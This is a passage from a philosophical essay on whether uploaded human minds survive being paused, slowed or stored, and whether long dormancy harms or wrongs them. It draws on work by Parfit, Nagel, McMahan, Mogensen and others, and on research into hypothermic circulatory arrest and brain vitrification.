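| 10⁻¹⁰ | about 11½ days |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | about 317 years |

The last two speeds are Hanson's middle and lowest estimates of the base speed. An em at 10⁻¹⁴ is still running, but more than three centuries pass between its steps. David's 500-year pause lasts about as long as one and a half of those steps. It would be strange if David died during his pause while the em survived a wait of similar length.

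The argument assumes that an upload survives the waits of normal running, and that if it survives a wait of some length, it would also survive a slightly longer one. It follows that an upload survives a wait of any length. Reasoning of this form can go wrong. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. With sand, though, the small changes obviously add up to a loss of grains. Anyone who rejects the argument about uploads has to name something that the upload gradually loses as the waits get longer, and it can't be anything in the upload's state.

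The relevant difference between a pause on disk and a long wait between two steps of the simulation could be activity in the hardware. During the wait, the simulated mind doesn't change, but thousands of chips finish their work at slightly different moments and exchange signals, and ordinary working memory rewrites its contents many times a second to stop them fading. This activity ends when the operator saves the mind to disk and switches off the chips. The difference matters only if a person depends on continuing activity in the hardware, a view that needs its own defence. The argument also doesn't apply to a mind on an analogue computer, which works with continuously changing quantities and has no steps.

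In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Paul Durham runs his Copy with longer and longer gaps between computed moments, and the Copy notices nothing. Durham then scrambles the sequence, jumping ten seconds ahead and computing the moments in between in reverse order. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers, Egan admits that this jump would almost certainly be impossible, because a computer can't reach the later state without working through thousands of earlier ones. He says he included it as the simplest way to dramatise the idea that the arrangement of a Copy's states in time shouldn't affect its experience.

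Egan also agrees with readers who say that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state follows entirely from its initial state, so it would give the same report however Durham ran the computation. It would say it had noticed nothing even if it had been unconscious throughout, or if a new person had replaced the old one at every step. The experiments do show that a gap leaves no trace in memory, so an upload can't tell by introspection whether it survived one.

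### Timing and cause

In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes that "a microsecond or a million years" could pass between two steps of an algorithm and it would still be the same algorithm. He treats this as a reason to doubt that a computation could be conscious. He argues that brains exist in continuous physical time, because living cells must constantly work against decay, and that experience flows rather than jumping from state to state. If consciousness depends on features like these, neither a running upload nor a paused one is a conscious person.

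Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives examples of how closely a brain's activity depends on its material. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Seth says that such points make the computational view less plausible without disproving it. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth considers might not be unique to living things. Some psychologists also dispute that experience flows continuously. They argue that the brain analyses visual input almost continuously but makes the result conscious only at separate moments, sometimes hundreds of milliseconds after the event.

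On an intermediate view, software can be conscious, but only if the machine's physical activity has the right rhythm. Seth mentions theories that link consciousness to neurons firing in synchrony at particular frequencies. Suppose a person needs a real rhythm of 40 cycles a second. For Anna, who runs at s = 1/17, the rhythm falls to between two and three cycles a second, and at s = 1/1,000 a single cycle takes 25 seconds. On this theory Anna might have no experiences at all, although she would remember having them. David runs at s = 1 before and after his pause, so the rhythm returns when he resumes. A timing requirement therefore undermines the middle of the argument from discrete steps, since it would make slow running worse than pausing.

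Others hold that each moment of a person's life must cause the next. A pause meets this condition, because David's state when he stopped determined the contents of the file, and the file causes his next state just as the contents of working memory would have done. If the file were lost and another machine produced an identical one by chance, the causal link would be missing.

In Egan's novel, some characters go further and accept the Dust Theory, on which states scattered across space and time can make up a mind. Egan writes that the theory meets the demand for real causes by treating causality as just correlations between states. He doesn't take the theory very seriously himself. He says that if every arrangement containing an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would vastly outnumber those who, like us, see uniform physical laws. One can think that David survives without accepting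 the Dust Theory, because a pause keeps his states in order and causally connected.

### Brains that have stopped

Surgeons already bring some patients' brains close to a stop. To repair the aorta near the heart, they may cool the patient and then halt the circulation, a procedure called hypothermic circulatory arrest. As the brain cools, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp breaks into bursts separated by longer and longer silences, then stops. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies with 3,287 patients and found that researchers often count the brain as silent when the signal stays below 2 microvolts for two to three minutes.

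The temperature at which the brain's electrical activity stops during cooling varies a great deal. *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system* (2011) gives an average of 17.5 °C, measured behind the nose. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* (2026) gives a range of 7.2 to 23.1 °C, measured in the esophagus. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 75 to 88 percent of patients still have some activity at 20 °C. Hughes, Browndyke and Mathew report that activity stops at about 18 °C on average and becomes continuous again at about 30 °C as the patient warms up.

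*The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* (2021) puts the safe limit for the nervous system at 30 to 40 minutes. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that the usual figure of 25 to 30 minutes rests mainly on clinical outcomes and that nobody had checked it systematically with sensitive brain scans and mental tests. They used data from the randomised trial GOT ICE, in which surgeons assigned 282 patients to one of three temperature ranges, the coldest at or below 20 °C and the warmest 24.1 to 28 °C. Of these patients, 251 completed the follow-up four weeks after surgery. Change in overall mental performance did not differ significantly between the coldest and warmest groups, but memory for structured verbal material was better preserved in the coldest group. Scans showed losses of grey matter and of connections between brain regions in all three groups.

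The procedure also harms some patients. In the studies McDevitt and colleagues reviewed, up to 21 percent of patients had neurological problems afterwards, ranging from confusion to paralysis.

Patients generally wake from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest recognisably themselves, which is strong evidence that a person's memories and character don't depend on unbroken electrical activity. It is weaker evidence that they would survive a complete stop, because scalp electrodes miss some activity, cold cells still use energy, and in GOT ICE the surgeons kept blood flowing to the brain during the arrest. Little is known about what patients experience during the arrest. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Keshavarz, Dickinson and colleagues) reports that no earlier study had explored this, and it aimed only to find out whether such research was feasible.

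### Tissue stored as glass

Cooling to far lower temperatures stops the chemistry as well. If water in the tissue freezes, ice crystals destroy connections between neurons. Vitrification avoids this by replacing much of the water with protective chemicals and cooling the tissue so quickly that it turns into a glass without forming ice. German, Akdaş and colleagues did this with slices of adult mouse brain a third of a millimetre thick (*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, 2026). They cooled the slices with liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, kept them cold for ten minutes to seven days, and rewarmed them at about 80 °C a second.

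The rewarmed slices used about three quarters as much oxygen as fresh ones. Slices that received the chemicals without the deep cooling used no more oxygen than the rewarmed ones, so the chemicals, rather than the stop itself, seem to have caused most of the loss. Neurons again sent one another spontaneous signals at the normal rate, although some cells in one region had become harder to excite.

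The team also tested long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after intense stimulation, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. About an hour after stimulation, responses were at 158 percent of their starting level in fresh slices and 138 percent in vitrified ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only eight slices in one group and seven in the other, the test could easily have missed a real weakening. At a different type of synapse, the vitrified slices showed a larger increase than the fresh ones.

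German and colleagues vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and stored them at −140 °C for one to eight days. Only about one attempt in three gave usable tissue. They excluded the others because the chemicals had spread poorly or because they could detect no electrical activity, and they acknowledge that their results may show the best case. In the tissue that did recover, long-term potentiation was normal. To measure it they had to cut the brain into slices, so no brain worked again as a whole and no mouse woke up. Such slices naturally deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours, so the team could not look for later damage.

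Similar work on human tissue is at an earlier stage. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (2026) reports that, after rewarming, small clusters of lab-grown human brain tissue had electrical activity similar to that of untreated clusters. It also gives preliminary evidence that vitrified clusters could be stored for more than a year.

These experiments weaken the idea that brain function depends on a process that must never stop. All molecular movement ceased in the glass, and when the tissue warmed up, the remaining structure was enough to restart activity. German and colleagues see this as support for the view that brain function emerges from brain structure.

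They didn't test whether a memory survives, though. Long-term potentiation shows that a synapse can still change, and a mouse could keep that ability while losing what it had learned. A better test would train mice first, then look in the rewarmed tissue for the changes the training had made. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, likewise recommends studying whether electrical responses connected with the encoding of memory are preserved.

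An upload's pause preserves more than vitrification does. Vitrification preserves the structure of the tissue but loses the signals passing through it, so a restarted upload would finish the sentence it had begun, but a person who recovered from vitrification probably would not. Rewarmed tissue, however, consists of the same cells in the same place as before, so we can't learn from its recovery whether a person could continue on different hardware, or whether software has experiences at all.

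### What different accounts of identity imply

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character, with the right kind of cause. David meets this condition. He wakes with exactly the mind he had when he stopped, so a 500-year pause changes him less than an ordinary afternoon would. Clara, after a century of work, may remember very little of her first year. Some versions of the view require the normal cause, which for humans is a living brain. That might rule out survival through uploading, but saving and loading a state is a normal cause for someone who is already an upload.

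Spare backup files complicate the answer only if somebody runs them. Suppose the custodian restarts David from two of his files at once. Both people are continuous with him, but they are two people, so they can't both be David. Philosophers who define identity as continuity without branching conclude that neither is. On their view, whether David survives in one building depends on whether somebody restarts a second file in another. Parfit thought such cases showed that identity isn't what we should care about, since David's relation to each of the two is as good as it would have been if the other had never woken.

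*The Human Animal* (Eric Olson, 1997) defends a different view, that each of us is a living organism. If that is right, no human ever becomes an upload, because copying information about an animal doesn't move the animal. Its supporters may still count the upload as a person, but their theory then gives no rule for when that person continues to exist. On this view, David's pause is a much smaller problem for him than his scan was. The vitrified tissue is more relevant to organisms, and supporters would have to decide whether a whole animal that was vitrified and later revived had been the same animal throughout.

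In *The Phenomenal Self* (2008), Barry Dainton identifies a person with a set of capacities for experience. The capacities belong together because, if they were all active, they would produce a single stream in which each experience runs into the next. If a person were the stream itself, they would stop existing whenever they fell into dreamless sleep. A sleeper keeps the capacities, so on this view the sleeper still exists.

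Whether David keeps his capacity for experience during a pause depends on what counts as a capacity. If his state is still on the chips and only the clock has stopped, restarting the clock is enough to bring back experience, as an alarm wakes a sleeper. If his state is on a disk in a vault, somebody has to find 40,000 chips and load his state onto them before he can experience anything. Strictly speaking, the disk has no more capacity for experience than a printed score has for making sound. Anyone who accepts this strict view should say either that David permanently stops existing when he goes into the vault or that he stops existing for a while and then returns.

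### Existing on and off

Philosophers call this second possibility intermittent existence. A watchmaker who takes a watch apart to clean it and puts the same parts back together returns the same watch to its owner, although arguably the watch didn't exist while it was in pieces. A football match is one match despite half-time. But John Locke held in the seventeenth century that one thing can't have two beginnings of existence. If he was right, a person who stopped existing during the pause can't come back into existence when the custodian loads the file.

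Locke's principle is hard to apply to the watch after it is taken apart and reassembled. We could insist that the watch existed all afternoon in pieces, or that the owner got back a new watch made of old parts, but we learn nothing more about what happened on the bench from either description. People accept the reassembled watch because it has the original parts in their original arrangement.

David's case is similar. He can be described as existing in the vault in a dormant form, or as absent for 500 years and then back. On both descriptions, the person who wakes is David, because his last state before the pause caused his first state after it. He has reason to fear the pause only on the third description, on which he ended and a replica began. Anyone defending that description has to say what the replica lacks, and the obvious candidate is unbroken activity. But if survival requires unbroken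 activity, patients whose brains fall silent during surgery may not survive the surgery either, and few people would accept that.

David is easier to think of as absent if he travels to another star as a radio signal. For about four years there might be no file anywhere, only a pulse of radiation crossing space. If he survives that, he doesn't need to be in a particular place, or in working order, at every moment of his life.

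### Alive, dead or neither

Surviving a pause is different from being alive during it. In *Confrontations with the Reaper* (1992), Fred Feldman uses suspended animation to criticise the idea that dying is simply ceasing to be alive. A frozen creature has no working metabolism, so it seems wrong to call it alive. But if it later revives, it hasn't died, or its revival would be a resurrection. On this reasoning, a creature can stop being alive without dying.

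Defining death as the permanent end of life doesn't solve the problem. Two frozen animals could be in the same condition until a technician thaws one, which walks away, and drops the other, which shatters. On this definition, the second animal died when it was frozen, even though it was no different from the first while both were in the freezer. It seems better to say that it died when it shattered, because until then it could have lived again. Feldman didn't find any definition he examined fully satisfactory.

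Steven Luper, in *The Philosophy of Death* (2009), also distinguishes suspended animation from death. He bases the distinction on the capacity to sustain oneself through vital processes, which a creature can keep while those processes are stopped. An upload has no biological vital processes, but a similar test can apply to it. A paused upload still has what it needs to resume its mental life if somebody supplies a machine.

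Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who writes about cryonics (freezing people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later), proposed a criterion that suits uploads better. In *The Molecular Repair of the Brain* (1994), he counts a person as dead only when the structures that hold their memories and personality are so damaged that nobody could recover the information, even in principle. He calls this information-theoretic death. By this criterion, David is not dead while his file is in the vault, and he dies when its last readable copy is gone.

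Merkle's criterion counts a person as dead only if he can't be recovered even in principle. Suppose David encrypted his file with a 256-bit key and the custodian has lost it. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and no computer could ever try them all, but the right one would still decrypt the file, so David isn't dead. Suppose instead that the key was a string of random digits as long as the file itself, used only once. When that key is destroyed, the encrypted file is equally consistent with every possible mind of the same size. By the same criterion David is then dead, even though every digit of the file remains and a friend waiting for him would see no difference between the two cases.

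Damage can also be partial. If a tenth of the file is lost, a custodian might rebuild a person who has David's character but no memory of his childhood. Applying Merkle's criterion then means judging how much must remain for David to have survived, as doctors have to judge in cases of severe brain injury.

### The person nobody restarts

Suppose that in 2526 the custodian has no money to run David and leaves him in the vault. In 2600 a fire destroys every copy. David certainly isn't alive after that, but the accounts differ on when he died.

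If death is the permanent end of conscious life, he died on the day of the pause. But nobody could have known this in 2599, since someone might still have restarted him, and then he would not have died that day. Some facts about a day do depend on what happens later, such as whether someone ate their last meal that day. It is harder to accept that death works this way. Of two paused people whose files were both intact, one would be dead and the other not, only because a fire would later destroy one of the files.

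On the criteria that depend on whether David could live again, he died in the fire, more than 500 years after his last experience on the day of the pause. We talk about people who die in their sleep the same way. If a man falls into dreamless sleep at eleven and his heart stops at four, we say he died at four, even though his last experience was at eleven.

Someone who thinks that David stopped existing when he entered the vault can't say that the fire killed him, because he no longer existed when it happened. They have to say that it prevented his return. Either way, the fire took from him any life he would have had after 2600.

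His return may have become impossible in practice at some point between the pause and the fire. If the last copy of the program that could run him disappeared in 2550, his file would have been useless unless somebody could work out how to read it again. By Merkle's criterion he was still not dead, because the information still existed. A court settling his estate might reasonably choose 2550 over the date of the fire.

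If there is no fire and the file stays intact in the vault forever but is never run, then by Merkle's criterion David never dies, though he never has another experience.

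## Whether long dormancy harms a person

A paused person feels nothing, and one who wakes has lost no memories and no years of life, so it isn't obvious why the wait would be bad for them. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) claims that most people wouldn't regard a temporary suspension of life, even a long one, as "in itself a misfortune". If doctors learned to freeze people without shortening their conscious lives, he thinks it would be inappropriate to pity those who were "temporarily out of circulation".

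Nagel uses suspension to work out why people object to death. If they objected to the long period without experience that follows it, they would also object to a long suspension and to the centuries before their birth. Few do, so he concludes that death is bad because it deprives a person of the good life they would otherwise have had, a view called the deprivation account. Nagel also supposes that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now and dying in it twenty years later. On his view, then, unconscious time does not benefit a person who never wakes or harm one who does.

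### Forty years now or forty years later

Suppose an upload called Edith is 40 and runs at human speed. Errors build up in her emulation as it runs and will end her life after another 40 subjective years. An operator pauses her, and a custodian restarts her 200 years later.

On the deprivation account, the harm that an event does to someone is the value of the life they would have had without it, minus the value of the life they have with it. If each of Edith's remaining years would have been worth a without the pause and is worth b after it, the harm is

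40 × a − 40 × b

If somebody had erased Edith, the harm would have been 40 × a. The length of the pause isn't in the formula, so it matters only if it changes b or makes her less likely to get her 40 years.

Nagel grants that b may be reduced, since family and friends may have died, the language may have changed, and the comforts of a familiar place and culture will be gone. He thinks these disadvantages wouldn't cancel the basic advantage of continuing to exist, but he is comparing a late waking with never waking. Edith can also compare her life with the one she would have had without the pause. On that comparison b may be far below a, and the pause may be one of the worst things that happened to her.

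The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks the deprivation account leaves something out, because many people dread above all that their life will be over forever. Her example, Limbo Man, wants to put this off as long as possible, so he would rather spend a century in a coma and then live one more year than live that year now and die. He would therefore see a pause as good in itself. *Kamm on the disvalue of death* (2015), a reply in the Journal of Medical Ethics, takes the opposite view, that death is bad only because of the future life lost.

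Christopher Belshaw also disagrees with Kamm in his review of her book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, which Berfrois reprinted in part as *Willhavehadism, Alloverism, Insultism*. He thinks Limbo Man would be better off having his last year now, in familiar surroundings, than later, in utterly alien ones. To show that delay alone is worth nothing, he imagines that all activity on Earth stops for a century and then resumes. Limbo Man gets exactly the year he would have had, a hundred years later, and Belshaw sees no reason to want this, since nobody can detect the difference.

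There would be no reason to fear it either. If the whole world had stopped along with Edith, she would wake to the same friends, the same job and the same language, and b would equal a. This gives a test for her losses. Any that would disappear if everything else had stopped too come from her circumstances, because the world went on without her.

### What different theories of a good life count

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, so they would compare the pleasure and pain in Edith's two possible stretches of 40 years. Her grief for the people she lost would count as a harm. If she recovers and enjoys the rest of her life as much as she would have enjoyed her old life, hedonists would find no further harm. They would also have to say that a drug to prevent the grief would remove most of the harm, which many people find hard to accept.

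In *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), the philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes two versions of the idea that what we don't experience can't harm us. On the narrow version, an event is bad for someone only if they experience it as bad. This implies that a pause can't be bad for Edith, but also that death can't be bad for anyone. On the wide version, an event is bad for someone only if it makes some difference to their conscious experience. Death does so by ending experience, and a pause does so if it leaves Edith to spend 40 years among strangers. McMahan rejects the narrow version because it implies that being ridiculed behind their backs isn't bad for people who believe they are loved, and he adds that such cases count equally against the wide version.

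Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires come true, whether or not they find out. Edith wanted to watch her daughter grow up, and no later happiness can fulfil that desire. She also wanted her daughter to have a good life, and this may have come true while Edith was in the vault. In *Desire, time and ethical weight*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a desire has more weight the longer a person holds it, measured in subjective time, and that a desire has no weight if it exists only while its owner is unconscious. If Edith had wanted something for ten years before the pause, it counts as a ten-year-old desire when she wakes. By clock time, it would count as 210 years old, and the pause would have made its frustration much worse without her noticing.

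On objective-list views, things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A list theorist can say that Edith is worse off for losing a thirty-year friendship even if she is just as cheerful with her new friends. Nagel's essay gives a more extreme example, in which a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. He doesn't mind his condition, but Nagel thinks most people would call it a severe misfortune for him, because of the person he could have been.

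McMahan also describes a man on a remote island whose life's work back home collapses on a Friday. The news would have reached him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. If the collapse was a misfortune for him, McMahan finds it hard to believe that it would not have been one had it happened shortly after his death. By the same reasoning, if Edith's life's work comes to nothing during the pause, that is bad for her whether or not she exists while her file sits in the vault, so we can judge the harms of dormancy without settling whether she does.

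McMahan later developed the idea of time-relative interests in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). On this view, the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how good it is and on how closely their present mind is tied to the mind that will enjoy it, for example through memory, intentions and character. He uses this to explain why death may be worse for a young adult than for a newborn, although the newborn loses more years.

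Edith's mind doesn't change during the pause, so her ties to the woman who wakes are as strong as her ties to herself a moment from now. The pause alone therefore takes nothing from her interest in the years that follow, but adjusting to a strange century might. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person's ties to her present self weaken by 1 percent per subjective year. Edith's next 40 years then count, from where she stands today, as about 33. If life after the pause changes her twice as fast, they count as about 27½. She has lost a sixth of her present interest in the future even if every year is as good as the one it replaced. (McMahan thinks that a person is a mind embodied in a particular brain, so he might doubt that an upload is the original person, but the calculation applies to whoever is in the file.)

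### What Edith loses

None of these theories counts the 200 blank years as bad in themselves. The damage comes from other losses, which grow at different rates.

| Loss | What does the damage | Effect of a longer pause |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | They live and die without her | Worse for about a century, then hardly any worse |
| Projects | Other people finish or abandon them | Depends on the project |
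| Skills and language | The world changes | Worse for many centuries |
| Events missed | They happen without her | Worse mainly in the first few decades |
| Property and standing | Laws, markets and custodians | Can go either way |
| Never waking | The pause itself, by adding years at risk | Always worse |

Losing her family and friends would probably hurt Edith most. If her daughter is eight, Edith would miss the rest of the girl's childhood during a ten-year pause. If her parents are 70, they may die during a twenty-year pause. After a century, almost everybody she knew with a biological brain will have died, so a second century would add little to this loss. A ten-year pause might therefore do a large part of the damage of a 200-year one.

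Friends who are uploads may still be there, but they will have lived 200 years without her at human speed, or 200,000 at s = 1,000, and may no longer remember her well. If they had paused with her, she wouldn't have lost them, so a family of uploads who must wait for something would be better off waiting together.

Some projects survive a pause intact. If Edith was halfway through writing a novel, her file preserves the plot exactly as she last thought of it. But if she was racing another mathematician to prove a theorem, her rival will have a 200-year lead. How much such losses matter depends partly on an old dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel holds that continued life always makes good things accessible, whereas Bernard Williams thought it good that we aren't immortal. Williams argued that people need desires that give them a reason to go on living, such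 as to raise a child or finish a work, and that in a long enough life these would run out. A pause could take away many of them all at once, although Edith, unlike Williams's immortal, can look for new ones in an unfamiliar world.

Edith's skills and language keep losing value long after her friends have died. An English speaker from 200 years ago could follow most conversations today, but one from a thousand years ago would understand almost nothing. If Edith needs two years to catch up, that takes 5 percent of her remaining life. The loss depends on how much the world changes, so the number of years is only a rough guide. In Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, a pause of one year might leave her further behind than 200 years would at today's pace.

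Edith loses less by missing 40 years of history than it might seem, because she sees a different 40 years instead, and nobody with 40 years left could have seen both. But she can't replace events that concerned her in particular, such as her father's funeral or her daughter's wedding.

Edith's property might even grow, since money that earns 2 percent a year above inflation multiplies about 52 times in two centuries. But courts in many countries can presume a missing person dead after seven years. If a legislature applied the same rule to paused uploads, Edith would lose her estate and her marriage at that point and nothing more later, whereas a different law would let her keep both.

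The risk of never waking differs from the other losses under Belshaw's test, because stopping everybody else wouldn't protect the file from a fault in its own storage. If Edith has a single copy and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, she has an 18 percent chance of being lost during the pause, which is an expected loss of just over seven of her 40 years. If she has several well-kept copies and only a tenth of the hazard is common to all of them, the expected loss is about nine and a half months. Nagel's remark applies only to a suspension that doesn't reduce a person's conscious life, so strictly it covers neither pause.

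### What she might gain

On the deprivation account, a pause benefits Edith if her life after it is better or longer than the life she would have had without it. She might sleep through a period of persecution, or one when computing was so expensive that she would have lived in poverty. A pause alone doesn't fix an internal problem. If she had toothache when the operator paused her, she will still have it when she wakes, unless the custodian repairs the fault first.

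Better medicine could be worth more. Suppose that in 200 years technicians can correct the errors in Edith's emulation and give her more than 40 years. With an 82 percent chance of waking, she would need about 49 years afterwards to expect the same 40. If they can offer her 80, she can expect about 65, 25 more than she would have had. These figures don't include the value of her friendships, and she might reasonably accept or refuse the loss of her friends for the extra years.

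Most of the personal losses come in the first few decades, whereas a cure may come at any time or never. After 60 years Edith may have lost nearly everyone and gained nothing, so a medium-length pause could be worse for her than either a short or a long one. Waking her then would end the risk to her file and stop her falling further behind, but it wouldn't give back what she has lost. The custodian would have to weigh those benefits against the chance of a later cure.

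The test that removes most of her losses also removes her gains, because if the whole world had stopped with her, there would be no new medicine and the persecution would continue when she resumed. Apart from the risk, and unless Limbo Man is right, a pause is neither a benefit nor a harm in itself.

### A life spread thinly

A slow upload, unlike a paused one, has experiences throughout the intervening centuries, so judging what its life is worth requires choosing between two ways of measuring how long an experience lasts.

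In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) propose a principle of the subjective rate of time. Where the length of an experience matters morally, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". Subjective duration in their sense differs from a person's impression of how long something took. Running an upload on a faster computer speeds up all its computations. A stimulant can make thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed, but they think the drug probably doesn't much change the speed of the brain's basic computations.

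Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the problem with an upload who receives a four-year prison sentence. For Anna, who runs at s = 1/17, four objective years would be only 86 days of experience, while four subjective years would keep her in prison for 68 calendar years. On their principle, a judge who wanted her punishment to be as severe as a biological prisoner's would choose the 68 years. By the same reasoning, if Anna has 40 subjective years left, they contain as much good and bad spread over 680 objective years as they would at human speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say they formulate the principle but don't argue for it.

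The blog post *The Value of Time* (2015) considers whether a life is worse for being shorter if the experiences are the same. It imagines God offering you the same full life in either of two universes, one of which runs a trillion times as fast. The post finds it odd that a difference nobody could detect should make a life worse, and notes that doubling the length of everything wouldn't seem to improve our lives. Yet a life that is over in a fraction of a second also seems bad, and the post finds it not unreasonable to prefer one second of torture that feels like an hour to an actual hour of torture. It attributes this conflict to two views of time. If time really passes, it makes sense to want to hurry past pain and linger over pleasure. If past and future events are as real as distant places, the same life is no worse for being shorter.

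Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that we have no good account of subjective duration that would make it matter for welfare. He considers two theories of why time sometimes feels slow. On the cognitivist theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up compared with the events we perceive. This would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. On the quantum theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them. Mogensen finds both theories attractive as explanations of the feeling, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the person's thoughts were moving faster or the pain was divided into more frames.

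Much of this concerns changes within one mind, which slowing Anna down doesn't produce. In a virtual house that runs at her own speed, her thoughts keep the same pace relative to what she sees, and an evening contains the same number of frames. Mogensen discusses cases like hers using a thought experiment about a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record all of Simone's neural activity throughout her life, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate it, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. Each run feels the same from the inside. Many people conclude that speed makes no difference to how good or bad the experiences are.

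Mogensen replies that this conclusion depends on how we match the moments of one run with those of another. If we match them by the clock, the runs feel quite different at the same moment. If we match them by subjective time, we have assumed that subjective time is what counts. If we allow any one-to-one matching, two experiences can feel the same at every matched moment without being equally bad. For example, a mind with almost no memory might have a constant pain that lasts one second, or an otherwise identical pain that lasts two. We can match each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, and the mind could never tell the matched moments apart, but the longer pain is surely worse.

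In an upload, two seconds of pain take twice as many simulation steps as one second, so the longer pain involves more simulated brain activity. Simone's fast and slow runs involve the same amount. A defender of the subjective measure can therefore call the two-second pain worse and Simone's lives equal without contradiction. Mogensen would still ask why simulated seconds should be the right measure. He also rejects the argument that identical computations must be equally good, because he thinks a theory of computation that leaves out time is likely to be incomplete as a theory of consciousness.

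Measuring by the clock also has strange results. Each of Anna's pleasures and pains would count 17 times as much as the same experience at human speed. An operator could benefit a happy person by slowing them down. Clara's century of work at s = 1,000 would count as only 36½ days of good or bad experience. At 10⁻¹⁰ of human speed, Hanson's middle estimate of the base speed, a headache that felt an hour long would count as more than a million years of pain.

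A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's online summary of his argument, suggests a way to avoid these results. Lowering a processor's clock speed only lengthens the waits between signals, and the commenter thinks these waits matter no more than time spent unconscious. On this view, Anna's life contains as much experience, measured in objective time, as a life at human speed, but with many short gaps. Even people who measure experience in objective time could then treat the two lives as equal.

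Mogensen allows in a footnote that if experience comes in bursts separated by gaps, a slower run might not fill more time with experience. He also mentions the alternative that consciousness holds each content until the next one replaces it, as a liquid crystal display does. If that is true of uploads, experience fills the waits between computational steps, and a slower life contains more of it. But then an operator who stopped the chips during Edith's toothache and left her state in working memory might have given her 200 years of toothache. Anyone who accepts the long headache at 10⁻¹⁰ has to explain why pain fills the waits between steps of a slow run but not a pause.

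Mogensen gives a 10 to 30 percent chance that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in a way that matters morally, but says his view isn't very stable. Jason Schukraft, who studied the question for the research group Rethink Priorities (2020), had put the chance at 70 percent. Still, whether we measure by subjective time or by the clock, spreading out a happy life doesn't make it worse. It is equally good by subjective time, and better by the clock if the waits count.

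A slow life can still be worse for other reasons. If a friend with a biological brain has 40 years to live, Anna will experience only two years and four months before they die. Each year of her life brings 17 years of change in language and work. Edith has to adjust once, after which the world moves at her own pace, but Anna has to adjust all her life. But Anna can say goodbye to people and look after her own affairs.

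The slower arrangement also exposes the person to danger for longer. The table gives the expected amount of life for someone with 40 subjective years left and a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year.

| How they spend the 40 years | Objective time needed | Expected years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| At human speed, starting now | 40 years | 39 |
| Paused for 200 years, then at human speed | 240 years | 32 |
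| At s = 1/17 | 680 years | 29 |
| At s = 1/1,000 | 40,000 years | 1 |

### Pausing someone against their will

Philosophers who write about death often treat being bad for someone and harming them as much the same thing, as Cyr does in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* Wronging someone is different, because a person can wrong another without leaving them worse off. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as it was. You lose nothing and never find out, but he has still wronged you by treating your house as his to use.

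To test whether an unwanted pause can be a wrong of this kind, we need an example in which the victim loses nothing. Suppose an operator secretly stops a whole virtual town for 200 years. Edith lives there with everyone she cares about, and the town has no dealings with the outside world. The files survive, and when the operator restarts the town, a conversation in the square continues from the middle of a word.

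The best case that he has wronged the people in the town is that he took power over them. For 200 years he alone decided whether any of them would live again, and they could neither object nor leave. He also chose which century they would live in without asking them. Nagel's remarks about betrayal support this case. He argues that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, not the reverse. If the people in the town learned what had happened, they would probably be angry, and their anger would seem to be a response to a wrong he had already done. The pause also resembles death in some of the ways that Kamm calls insulting. Like death, it takes away something a person already had and moves them from a good state to a neutral one, though only for a time.

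Someone who denies that the pause wronged anyone can ask what the complaint is. If it is the danger, we can suppose that the files were perfectly safe. If it is a missed chance to do something in those 200 years, then the people did lose something and the example fails. The only complaint left is that the operator didn't ask. But operators might pause uploads for a tenth of a second without asking whenever they move them between machines, and few people would think that wrongs anyone. To the person paused, 200 years are no different from a tenth of a second. Ripstein's intruder used somebody's bed, but the operator didn't use the people in the town or anything they owned.

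The comparison with a brief maintenance pause is a good argument against making the wrong depend on the length of the pause, but a weaker one against making it depend on control. A jailer who pauses an uploaded prisoner for a tenth of a second between two words, just to prove that he can, seems to commit a small wrong, even though a maintenance pause can be as short. An upload accepts maintenance as part of being run, whereas the jailer has made a decision that wasn't his to make. A longer pause is worse because it usually brings more danger and overrides more of the person's plans. The case that dormancy can wrong a person therefore seems stronger than the case that it harms them, provided that the wrong rests on who had the right to decide.

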